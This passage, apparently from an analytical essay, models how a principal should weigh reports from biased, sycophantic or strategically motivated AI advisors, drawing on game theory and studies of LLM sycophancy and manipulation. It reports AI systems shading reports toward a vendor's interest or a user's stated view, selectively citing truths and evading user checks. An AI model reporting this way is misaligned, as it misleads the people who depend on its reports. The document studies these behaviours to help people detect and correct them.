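If she knows only that the AI understates by 4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the weight falls to 16/36, or 0.44, and a report of 8 gives an estimate of 16.4. The standard deviation of her belief is 3.0, compared with 1.8 when she knew the bias. Asking the same AI repeatedly would hardly help, because all its answers share the same bias, and even removing all the noise would raise the weight only to 0.5.

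Accounting researchers developed these ideas for company earnings. The lecture slides *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025) explain a 1989 model by Stein in which a manager gains from a higher share price but incurs a cost for inflating reported earnings. Investors know the manager's incentive and subtract the inflation exactly. The manager gains nothing from it but can't stop, because investors would subtract the usual amount from an honest figure too. In 2000, Fischer and Verrecchia dropped the assumption that investors know how much the manager cares about the share price. Investors can then correct for the inflation only on average, and they give reported earnings less weight.

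Jiang also cites a test of this prediction by Ferri and colleagues. In 2006, new US rules made companies disclose more about executives' pay, which gave investors a better idea of managers' incentives. The affected companies' share prices then responded more strongly to their earnings reports.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes lying from deceiving. A false report doesn't deceive a principal who expects the distortion, and a true report can deceive her if she wrongly expects one. If the AI honestly reports 12 faults but she believes it always understates by 4, she takes the signal to be 16 and estimates 16.8 faults instead of 13.6.

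A known bias is harmless only if she can invert it, meaning that each report could have come from only one signal. She can invert the constant shift that Hasani Balyani and colleagues found, but not the bias of an AI that always says "safe". She can also lose information at the ends of a scale. If an AI adds 0.2 to every probability but can't go above 1, it reports 1 for every signal from 0.8 upwards.

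The normal model also discounts a report equally whether or not it suits the vendor, while a mixture of types discounts reports that suit the vendor more heavily. Suppose the AI has no bias with probability 0.8 and understates by exactly 4 with probability 0.2. A report of 8 faults, which suits the vendor, lowers the probability that the AI is honest to 0.35. A report of 24 raises it to 0.93. The mixture is the better model if the principal suspects that an advisor is either honest or trying to sell something.

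### Whether people and language models discount for motive

People discount advice because of the advisor's motives, but sometimes when they shouldn't. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026), participants guessed the colour of a hidden pot over several rounds, using hints from an advisor who had drawn balls from it. The advisor was unbiased with a known probability, and otherwise profited whenever the guesser chose one particular colour. A guesser with no other information should always follow the hint, because any chance that the advisor is unbiased makes the named colour the more likely one. When bias was possible, participants followed human advisors only about 75% of the time.

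Participants trusted a hint less the more often the advisor had repeated it, but not when the rules excluded bias. They also resisted hints that had just changed, although in the theory a biased advisor never changes its hint. A change therefore shows that the advisor is honest, but also that the evidence is close to balanced. When bias was possible, participants followed correct hints less often than when it was excluded, but still followed many wrong ones. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that participants had trouble telling an honest mistake from manipulation.

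Participants followed a computer program's hints more often than a person's, especially when the advisor was biased, even though they knew the program might be biased too. Following the hints more often brought them closer to the best strategy in this game. A principal with other evidence to weigh could lose by following a possibly biased program so readily.

Language models increasingly read advice and advertising on people's behalf, so how they discount claims for the speaker's motives matters as well. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, asked models how much they trusted a speaker, how much the speaker stood to gain, and how good the recommended product was. They then calculated what a rational listener would think of the product, given the model's own answers about trust and gain. In short invented scenarios, the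 correlation between the rational opinion and the model's own was 0.79 to 0.91 for four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. For 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, the correlation was below 0.2 for each of the three models tested. Adding a sentence telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised it, but to no more than 0.31.

Much newer models have a similar weakness. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, tasks such as finding the best genuine offer among online listings, while a second model sent them advice. Their success rate was about 70% without advice, and it fell by an average of 41 percentage points when the advisor had instructions to mislead. When asked to rate the advice from −1 to 1, the models gave the misleading advice −0.47 on average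 and the helpful advice 0.54, but they didn't use that judgment when they acted.

Robinson and colleagues then added a two-type error model, in which the advisor is either benevolent or malicious. A separate copy of the model rates the advised action without seeing the advisor's argument. If the rating is v, the program uses a likelihood of (1 + v)/2 under a benevolent advisor and (1 − v)/2 under a malicious one, then moves its probability of benevolence part of the way to the Bayesian posterior. This recovered 36 points when the advice was bad but lost 17 when it was good.

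Part of that loss comes from the settings. The agent overrides its own choice only if the probability of benevolence exceeds its estimated success rate without advice, which was often around 0.7. Starting from 0.5, even a perfect rating raises the probability only to 0.75. The ratings are also the agent's own opinions, so the program can't distinguish bad advice from good advice that the agent fails to appreciate, and it counts both as evidence of malice.

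A receiver can also be too suspicious. Nik Khah gave three older models the scorekeeper game with the checked result that settles it, and asked for a one-letter answer with no written reasoning. Qwen2.5 72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time when nothing in the game had changed.

### Choosing α and the list of types

Nobody has a table showing how often AI advisors of a given kind are honest. Tests such as MASK offer some guidance, but a model's honesty varies with the situation, so the principal's 0.8 is largely a guess.

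If she is unsure of α, she can put a probability distribution on it, which statisticians call a hierarchical prior. For a single report, only the mean of α matters, because the likelihood is linear in α. If she thinks α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1, a "safe" report brings her probability of safety to 0.77, the same as if she were certain that α is 0.8. The spread matters when she consults several AIs from the same vendor, because catching one lying would lower her trust in the others.

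She may not need a precise value for α. With an even prior and a type that always says "safe", a "safe" report raises her probability that it is safe to at least 80% whenever α is at least 6/7, about 0.86. If she needs 80% to install, she only has to judge whether α is at least that high.

Her guess about which types to include matters more. Suppose she moves half of the 0.2 from the type that always says "safe" to the type that inverts its signal. Her belief after "safe" hardly changes, from 0.77 to 0.75, but her belief after "unsafe" nearly doubles, from 0.10 to 0.19. A report against interest is therefore strong evidence only if she has good reason to think that nobody behind the AI would gain from a false alarm.

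A hierarchical prior can cover motives too. The rational listener that Wu and colleagues used has a prior over how much the speaker cares about the listener's welfare and another over what the speaker stands to gain, and it computes which statements each combination would favour. This allows for far more kinds of advisor than a list of two types. But somebody still has to choose the priors, and the model's speaker expects to be taken literally, which a sophisticated advisor would not.

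Valsecchi describes an alternative from Epstein and Schneider, in which the decision-maker keeps a set of likelihoods and discards those that explain past observations much worse than the best one does. Without past observations, the principal has a range of beliefs. If α is 0.8 and she can't tell whether the other type inverts its signal or always says "safe", her belief is between 0.74 and 0.77 after "safe" and between 0.10 and 0.26 after "unsafe". All of these are below 80%, so she would not install the update.

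## Advisors that tell the principal what she already believes

A sycophantic AI reports what agrees with the principal's stated belief, whatever the evidence. She therefore sets the direction of the bias when she words her question, often without noticing, whereas bias from a vendor's interest has the same direction whoever asks. Her error model also needs to include what she had already told the AI.

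Suppose she thinks an update is safe with probability 0.7 and says so when she asks. The examination is 90% accurate, but with probability π, the sycophancy rate, the AI disregards the result and repeats her view. The probability that it says "safe" is then

if the update is safe: (1 − π) × 0.9 + π

if the update is unsafe: (1 − π) × 0.1 + π

Here "unsafe" is the report against interest, and it keeps its full weight for any π below 1.

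Current models differ widely in π. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice questions along with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. If those rates carried over to software updates, the principal's beliefs would be:

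| Sycophancy rate π | P("safe" given safe) | P("safe" given unsafe) | Her belief after "safe" | Her belief after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 | never sent |

When the more sycophantic model agrees with her, she should raise her probability only from 0.70 to 0.74. If she believed the AI was honest, she would raise it to 0.95.

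### Why an AI agrees

The usual explanation is that people who compare answers tend to prefer the one that agrees with them, so training on their ratings rewards agreement. Shapira and her colleagues' results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. When they told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, the models deferred to the user about as often as before. The same wrong claim swayed the models even more when the prompt attributed it to a credible source. On this account, a model treats the user's opinion as evidence and gives it too much weight.

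The principal has to make much the same correction either way. If the AI counts her opinion as evidence, its report partly reflects that opinion, so she again has to avoid counting shared evidence twice.

A low sycophancy rate can also be a sign of stubbornness. When a source was described as reliable, Opus 5 adopted its suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. When Shapira and colleagues added prompts warning against sycophancy, the models became less sycophantic but also less willing to follow reliable sources, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

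A company can benefit from a sycophantic AI even when nobody rewards agreement. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants its AI to look as precise on the user's topic as it is on the advertised ones. A precise advisor relies more on its own evidence, so its estimates tend to be further from what the user expected. A less precise AI can imitate this by exaggerating, but its estimates are also further from the truth, so it loses credibility whenever the user checks one. If she mostly checks the estimates that surprise her, the AI can avoid scrutiny by staying close to her view.

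In the worked example, the AI as advertised would put a weight of 0.97 on its own evidence, but the actual AI puts a weight of only 0.3 on it. If the user checks a quarter of all answers at random, the company does best by moving every estimate about 19% further from her expectation. If she checks up to a quarter of the surprising answers and hardly any of the others, the company does best by moving about 85% of estimates towards her expectation. No pattern of checking makes honest reporting the best policy in this model. Checking every answer comes closest in the example, but the company still does best by exaggerating by about 6%.

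### A hundred rounds with a sycophantic chatbot

Over a long conversation, the principal's belief affects the report, which affects the belief she states next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this loop. Their user is trying to find out which of two things is true, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she starts at even odds. In the simulation vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

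1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two data points. Each one favours "safe" with probability 3/5 if vaccines are safe and 2/5 if they are dangerous.
3. With probability 1 − π, the bot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. With probability π, it makes whatever claim about the data would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, true or not.
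4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

Each conversation lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user ever became 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

The first user is naive and treats every claim as an honest random draw. Each claim then shifts her odds by a factor of 3/2 toward "dangerous" or "safe", so she becomes 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous once she has heard twelve more claims for "dangerous" than for "safe". The chance that she ever reaches that point with an honest bot is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. If the bot is sycophantic, a user who has become convinced that vaccines are dangerous hears a claim supporting her with probability 0.4 + 0.6π. When π exceeds 1/6, this probability is more than half, and she tends to drift further from the truth.

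The rate of false certainty was significantly higher than with the honest bot even at π = 0.1, and it reached 0.5 at π = 1. At π = 1 the bot's claims carry no information about vaccines, and the user becomes certain of one answer or the other depending on the opinions she happened to voice first. Another bot made random claims just as often but ignored her opinion. It misled fewer users at every π above 0, so false claims alone don't explain the effect.

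Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to let the bot report only true data. This lowered the rate of false certainty, but the rate still rose with π, because the bot could choose which of its two facts to mention. When vaccines are safe and the user has said "dangerous", at least one of the two facts supports her 64% of the time, compared with 84% if vaccines were dangerous. The naive user counts any fact as evidence of 1.5 to 1 for the side it supports. A user who knew that the bot always mentioned a supporting fact when it had one would count such a fact as 84 to 64, or 1.3 to 1, in favor of her view, and an opposing fact as 36 to 16, or 2.25 to 1, against it.

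The second remedy was to tell the user exactly how the bot works, but not its level of sycophancy, π. She starts by treating all values of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates her beliefs about π and vaccines together. On average she learns how sycophantic the bot is, and if it is very sycophantic, she stays near even odds about vaccines. False certainty became much rarer, but for π from 0.1 to 0.5 it was still significantly more common than with an honest bot. It declined from 0.6 upwards, where she quickly noticed the flattery.

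With both remedies together, the rate was again lower than for naive users, but it rose with π and was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The truthful bot did more harm to informed users than the bot that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than fabrications.

### How wrong an ideal Bayesian can be

This work is a simulation, although United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes it as a "formal mathematical proof" that a perfectly rational person can be driven to delusion. The results that can be proved about the simulation's informed user are more reassuring.

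The naive user applies Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong error model, since she is sure that π is 0. The informed user has the right one. Let L be the probability of the conversation so far if vaccines are dangerous, divided by its probability if they are safe, with both averaged over her beliefs about π. She started at even odds, so L is also her odds that vaccines are dangerous, and 99% confidence means L = 99. If vaccines are in fact safe, the next reply r multiplies L, on average, by

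Σᵣ P(r | safe) × P(r | dangerous) / P(r | safe) = Σᵣ P(r | dangerous) = 1

L therefore does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, a quantity that is never negative and stays level on average has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. L starts at 1, so the informed user has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood. This limit holds however long the conversation lasts and however skilfully the bot chooses its claims, provided that she has modelled it correctly. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender sways a judge who knows its strategy, but the same limit applies there.

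The limit is an average over π, weighted by her prior. The simulations are consistent with this limit. The informed user's rate rises at moderate values of π and falls at high ones, and Chandra and colleagues call some of the increases over the honest bot small. With 10,000 conversations per setting and rates near 1%, a difference of about 0.3 percentage points is statistically significant.

So the title claims too much if an ideal Bayesian is someone whose error model is right. Sycophancy can still hurt her, because the limit is on the average rate and particular bots can exceed it. If her prior puts weight w on the range of π found in real bots, the limit for those bots is 1/(99w). Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for frontier models in 2025. A uniform prior gives that range a weight of 0.2, which raises the limit to about 5%. Even a rise of 0.1 percentage points would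 affect a million people if a billion used the bot.

The larger danger is that real users resemble the naive user. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a study in which people who talked to agreeable AIs became more convinced that they were right, and still preferred those AIs. Knowing about flattery may not protect users from it. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. The informed user in their model would have discounted what the bot told her, so the model doesn't explain these cases.

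### More confidence without more knowledge

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studies a subtler kind of sycophant, which gives the user examples of the sort she would see if her hypothesis were true. She takes them for independent evidence and updates on them.

Suppose the principal is 70% sure of a hypothesis and 30% sure of its rival, and she names one of them to the AI with those probabilities. Averaged over the hypotheses she might name and the examples the AI might then show her, her updated belief in the first hypothesis is still 70%. The examples give her no information about the world beyond what she supplied. In any one conversation, though, her belief moves towards certainty. Among many such users, about 70% end up sure of the first hypothesis and 30% sure of the second, whichever is true.

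In an experiment to test this, 557 people attempted a version of a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that fitted the true rule. Most people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2", so a sequence like 8-10-12 appears to confirm their mistaken guess.

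| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm. Compared with random sequences, it cut the discovery rate by 23.6 percentage points, and confidence differed by 1.92 standard deviations. The confirming and contradicting chatbots differed by 1.04 standard deviations in confidence, but their discovery rates did not differ statistically significantly. A fifth chatbot, told to be enthusiastic and make participants feel clever, had a discovery rate of 11.8%.

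Dropout may explain some of the effect of random sequences, since 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. The puzzle was also abstract, and the stakes were low. Still, contradicting participants' guesses helped less than showing them random sequences. A chatbot that sets out to contradict the user also lets her guess determine what she sees, so asking an AI to play devil's advocate is a poor substitute for asking it a neutral question.

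In a much broader experiment, sycophantic advice did more good than harm. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, ranging from investing to sharing money. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chat than without it. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the chat to widen the gap.

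A principal whose AI shades its reports towards her existing view can correct for this as an uncertain bias whose sign depends on her leaning. Suppose one principal expects 24 faults in a software update and another expects 16, each with a variance of 16. The AI finds 20, with a noise variance of 4, but shades its report by 3 towards each principal's view, so it tells the first 23 and the second 17. If both expect shading with a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, they remove the expected shading and give the result a weight of 16/(16 + 4 + 4), or 2/3. Their estimates become 21.3 and 18.7, and the gap shrinks from 8 faults to 2.7. If they use the same weight without removing the shading, the gap shrinks only to 6.7.

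The results fit this account fairly well. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, the convergence almost disappeared, as one would expect if people discount only the flattery they are used to. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than those who used it less. The standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

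In the number-puzzle experiment, the chatbot could help only through its choice of examples, and it based that choice on the user's guess. In the decision experiment, the AI could also supply facts and arguments that the user had missed, and it made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. The harm from tilting a report toward the user's belief therefore depends on how much the report still varies with the facts.

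### Removing the tilt does not restore the information

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, model an AI that knows more than the person it advises. Its payoff depends on both its accuracy and how well off she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. If she is sophisticated, she anticipates the tilt and subtracts it. She still learns less than she would from an honest advisor, because the AI's messages also vary less with the state of the world.

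An example, separate from their model, shows why subtraction isn't enough. Suppose the principal's uncertainty about the number of faults has a variance of 16, and vague wording adds an error with a variance of 4 to the report. If the report rises by one fault for each extra fault the AI finds, she gives it a weight of 16/20, or 0.8. If it rises by half a fault, she has to double it to recover the finding, which also doubles the error and raises its variance to 16. The weight she gives the doubled report is then 16/32, or 0.5, even though she knows the tilt exactly.

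People who underestimate the AI's incentive do worse. They mistake accommodation for information, and their political preferences then distort their beliefs about facts. Egorov and Sonin also find that better-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice. The distortion matters most when a person's preferences and beliefs diverge, as when she hopes a policy works but doubts that it does. In this model, it is milder when hopes and beliefs coincide, which is the usual worry about echo chambers. More sophisticated readers interpret the AI's messages better, but their sophistication can also make those messages worse.

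Egorov and Sonin show that a principal can measure how much the report responds to the facts by varying her stated preferences and her stated beliefs independently of each other. This is useful when she can't change the facts themselves. For example, she can't make an unsafe update safe to see what the AI would say.

In a simple model, the AI's report is a weighted average of what it found, what the principal says she expects and what she says she hopes for. To estimate the weights, she asks about the same update in several fresh conversations. If raising her stated expectation by 10 faults raises the report by 3, and raising her stated hope by 10 raises it by 2, those weights are 0.3 and 0.2. The finding then has a weight of 0.5, assuming the three weights add up to 1. Without that assumption, the test measures only how much the report shifts with what she says.

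Researchers can run similar tests from outside. *AI Pandering* (2026) audited ChatGPT and Grok by having language models pose as users with different politics, to see whether the chatbots described the political world differently to each user.

### Keeping one's own view out of the question

The simplest defence is for the principal to ask before she says what she thinks. She loses nothing, because she will combine the report with her own prior afterwards. She should still give the AI the facts it needs, such as test logs, including those that count against her view. For example, she could attach the full logs and ask "Is this update safe?" rather than "This looks fine to me, doesn't it?"

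A principal may reveal her opinion even when she tries to withhold it. Asking about the risks of an update hints that she is worried, and the AI may remember earlier conversations. Researchers at MIT and Penn State found that over long conversations, memory and stored user profiles often made models more agreeable or more likely to mirror the user's views, according to MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. It is therefore safer to ask in a new conversation with memory off than at the end of a long one.

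If her view is already obvious, she can ask twice in separate conversations, once as someone who thinks the update is safe and once as someone who thinks it is unsafe. Suppose the AI bases both answers on the same examination. If it answers "safe" both times, the second answer contradicts the view she gave, so it must have come from a good signal, and the pair has the full likelihood ratio of 9. If it agrees with her both times, the ratio is 1 and she should keep her prior. This would happen about one time in five with a sycophancy rate of 0.21, and nearly four times in five with a rate of 0.78.

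## Advice from an advisor that cannot bind itself to honesty

A sycophantic AI adjusts its report to the opinion the principal voices, and she can often keep her opinion to herself. It is harder for her to hide how she will act on a report, which is what a strategic advisor adjusts to, because an advisor that knows her aims can work out her response to each answer. Game theorists call this setting cheap talk. Sending a report doesn't directly affect the advisor's payoff, nobody can verify the report, and it doesn't commit the advisor to anything.

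### An error model that has to reproduce itself

With a strategic advisor, the principal's choice of error model changes the reports she gets. The process runs in a loop:

1. She assumes a likelihood for each report in each state of the world.
2. Bayes' rule turns this into a belief, and so a decision, after each report.
3. The advisor anticipates those decisions and, for each signal, sends the report that serves it best.
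4. This reporting strategy implies a likelihood for each report in each state.

Her error model is right only if the likelihood in step 4 matches the one she assumed in step 1. Such a likelihood is a fixed point of the loop, and her rule and the advisor's are then in equilibrium.

Suppose the principal must choose what share of her company's computers to update. The AI knows the right share, x, while she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she chooses a, her loss is (a − x)². The vendor wants a few more installations, so the AI's loss is (a − x − b)², where the bias b is 0.04.

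If she takes the report at face value, the AI reports x + 0.04 and gets exactly the share it wants. If she then subtracts 0.04, it reports x + 0.08, and if she subtracts 0.08, it reports x + 0.12. This would never stop on a scale with no upper end, but if the scale ends at 1, the exaggerated reports bunch at the top, where she can no longer tell one value of x from another.

However its reports are worded, an AI with any bias, however small, would abandon a strategy that let her recover x exactly. Under such a strategy, when the right share was 0.50, the AI could send the report that belonged to 0.54, and she would choose 0.54.

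### Dividing the scale into intervals

Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of this kind of game, the advisor in effect reveals only which of several intervals, or cells, contains x. Two conditions determine the boundaries. First, a principal who knows only that x lies between tⱼ₋₁ and tⱼ minimises her expected loss by choosing the midpoint, aⱼ. Second, an AI that sees x exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between reporting the cell above and the cell below. If it preferred to report the upper cell, so would an AI that saw a slightly lower x, and the boundary would have to move down.

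At the boundary tⱼ the AI wants a share of tⱼ + b, so this must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁)/2 = (tⱼ₋₁ + 2tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/4

Rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each cell is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. The AI always has an incentive to claim the next cell up, but the extra length deters it by putting that cell's midpoint above what the AI wants.

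If the first cell has length ℓ, the lengths of N cells add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N cells fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible number is

N = −1/2 + 1/2 × √(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number

With b = 0.04, the expression comes to 3.07, so the AI can distinguish at most four cells. The first has length (1 − 0.96)/4 = 0.01, and each of the others adds 0.16:

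| Right share x | Length of the cell | Share the principal chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 to 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

At x = 0.51, for example, the AI wants 0.55, which is 0.205 away from both 0.345 and 0.755.

Two cells fit only if b is less than 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, the AI can convey nothing, even though both parties would still want more installations when x is higher.

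The AI also loses when it cannot bind itself to honesty. In the four-cell equilibrium, the principal's average squared error is 0.0132, so her typical error (the square root) is about 11 percentage points, even though the AI wants her estimate to be only 4 points above the truth. The AI's average loss is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 if she always learned the truth. The AI would gain by committing to honesty, but in cheap talk a promise to be honest is not binding.

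### Reading a precise number

The equilibrium determines which cell the AI reveals, but not the words it uses. Blume, Lai and Lim's 2017 survey, *Strategic Information Transmission*, gives an example in which the sender says "the state is 1" whenever the state is in the top cell. Almost all of these statements are false. A listener who knows the strategy still learns that the state is in the top cell, though she would usually decide better if she knew the exact state.

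Suppose instead that the AI names a number drawn at random from its cell, and the principal hears "0.62". The likelihood of this report is the same for every x between 0.51 and 1, and zero everywhere else. The likelihood ratio between 0.55 and 0.95, for example, is 1, so the exact number is no evidence of where x lies within the interval. She should conclude only that x is between 0.51 and 1, and choose the midpoint, 0.755.

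She learns more from low numbers than from high ones. A report from the second cell narrows x to an interval of length 0.17, while a report from the top cell narrows it only to one of length 0.49. As with the AI that leaned towards "safe", the reports that suit the vendor least are the strongest evidence.

If the AI has only an estimate of x, the same derivation applies to the estimate, provided all its values are equally likely. With squared losses, both parties care only about the expected value of x. The estimate's error adds to the principal's uncertainty, so competence and reporting strategy still enter her error model separately.

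### Which equilibrium to expect

Even a principal who knows the AI's bias exactly can't deduce its strategy, because a bias of 0.04 allows equilibria with one, two, three or four cells. In the one-cell equilibrium, called babbling, the reports carry no information and she ignores them, as with the AI that always said "safe". Valsecchi notes that a listener's expectation of worthless advice is self-fulfilling.

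Suppose the AI's report means "the cell that contains 0.45". What the principal should do depends on the equilibrium:

| Cells | Boundaries | Her choice after "0.45" | Her typical error over all x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.710 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.51 | 0.340 | 0.116 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.345 | 0.115 |

Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most cells because both parties prefer it before x is known. That shared preference makes the equilibrium desirable, but is a weaker reason to predict that it will occur. Game theorists usually discard implausible equilibria by restricting what a listener may believe after an unexpected message. As Blume and colleagues explain, such tests fail here because any cheap-talk equilibrium can be rewritten so that the sender uses every message, leaving none unexpected.

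Joseph Farrell proposed a different test, which assumes a shared language. Suppose the two are babbling, so the principal always chooses 0.5, and the AI unexpectedly says "the right share is below 0.28". If she believed this, she would choose 0.14. The AI prefers that choice to 0.5 exactly when x is below 0.28, so the statement is credible and Farrell's test rejects babbling. But the test also rejects the four-cell equilibrium, where "the right share is above 0.78" is credible for the same reason. In games like Crawford and Sobel's, it rejects every equilibrium whenever an informative one exists.

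A later test by Chen, Kartik and Sobel rejects an equilibrium if the sender with the lowest x would rather reveal x. When x is 0, the AI wants a share of 0.04. If it revealed x, the principal would choose 0, which is 0.04 too low for the AI. With four cells she chooses 0.005, which is only 0.035 too low, so the AI prefers not to reveal x. With three cells she chooses 0.087, which is 0.047 too high, so the AI would rather reveal x. With one or two cells her choice is even further from what the AI wants, so only the four-cell equilibrium passes.

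Whether the AI babbles matters a lot to the principal, far more than whether it uses three cells or four. These tests give her some reason to rule out babbling when the bias is small, provided the AI reasons as the theory assumes.

### Eight language models as senders

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether language models reason this way. Each prompt gave the model the value of x, the bias and the model's own aim, and asked for one short message. They used five biases from 0 to 0.12 and the same 200 values of x for every combination of model, bias and prompt. They planned 12,000 calls to four models in advance, then added further prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. This brought the total to 39,569 calls. One of the eight models, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies, so they left it out of the pooled results.

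The information score measures how well the messages identify which of 20 equal slices of the scale contains x. It is 1 if they identify the slice and 0 if they reveal nothing about it.

| Bias | Most cells possible in equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
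| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the best equilibrium allows. They mostly announced x plus their bias. They conveyed almost the same information whether the prompt told them to maximise their payoff or stressed the importance of honesty.

Lack of ability doesn't fully explain this. When told how many cells the equilibrium has, the reasoning models could often name a correct one, while the other four models did so in at most 0.5% of messages. With a bias of 0.04, GPT-5.5 placed boundaries at 0.1803 and 0.5118, close to the theoretical values of 0.18 and 0.51.

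The researchers also tested prompts that overstated the number of cells by two, giving a number that no equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash did not follow the stated number in 9% to 35% of its messages and named a cell of the true equilibrium instead. No other model did this in more than 2% of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the prompt, using labels such as "Interval 9". GPT-5.5 may have been applying a textbook formula from its training data to whatever number it was given.

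Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the models also had no reason to be vague. The receiver was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each model's messages. It learned that the numbers were too high by b, subtracted b and recovered x. With a bias of 0.04, an AI that announces x + 0.04 to such a receiver has a loss of 0.0016, compared with 0.0148 if it names only the cell. Telling the models the number of cells increased their losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

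Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted the program after collecting the messages, so the models had no reason to exaggerate further to offset a correction the receiver had already settled on. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness is to their advantage.

They also report that their first analysis was wrong. Their original program for decoding messages into estimates of x took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line from those numbers to x. This works if every message is a bare number. But when the prompt mentioned cells, some messages contained "Interval 7" and others gave a range such as 0.51 to 0.74, and the decoder put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. With a bias of 0.01, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages gave the exact equilibrium boundaries, but the analysis found two cells and an information score of 0.17.

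The corrected decoder uses the midpoint of a stated range, fits a line only to bare numbers, and treats labels as categories. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The researchers also added a simple text search for correctly stated cells, which can't go wrong in the same way because it involves no fitting. A principal who fits an error model to an AI's old messages could make the same mistake and conclude that a clear advisor was babbling.

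### People in the same game

People also reveal too much. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Cai and Wang had senders observe one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and choose a set of these numbers. The receiver then saw a number drawn at random from that set. Senders conveyed less information as the two players' preferences diverged, but still more than in equilibrium. Even when babbling was the only equilibrium, senders were too truthful and receivers too trusting. Average payoffs still stayed close to the equilibrium level.

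Cai and Wang explained this by assuming that people reason only a few steps about each other's strategies. A level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender exploits a trusting receiver, a level-1 receiver corrects for that, and so on. About 75% of participants fitted one of these types or a "sophisticated" type that responds best to how the others actually behave. Most senders were at level 1 or 2. The most common message was "9", the highest number, which a level-2 sender sends regardless of what it has seen.

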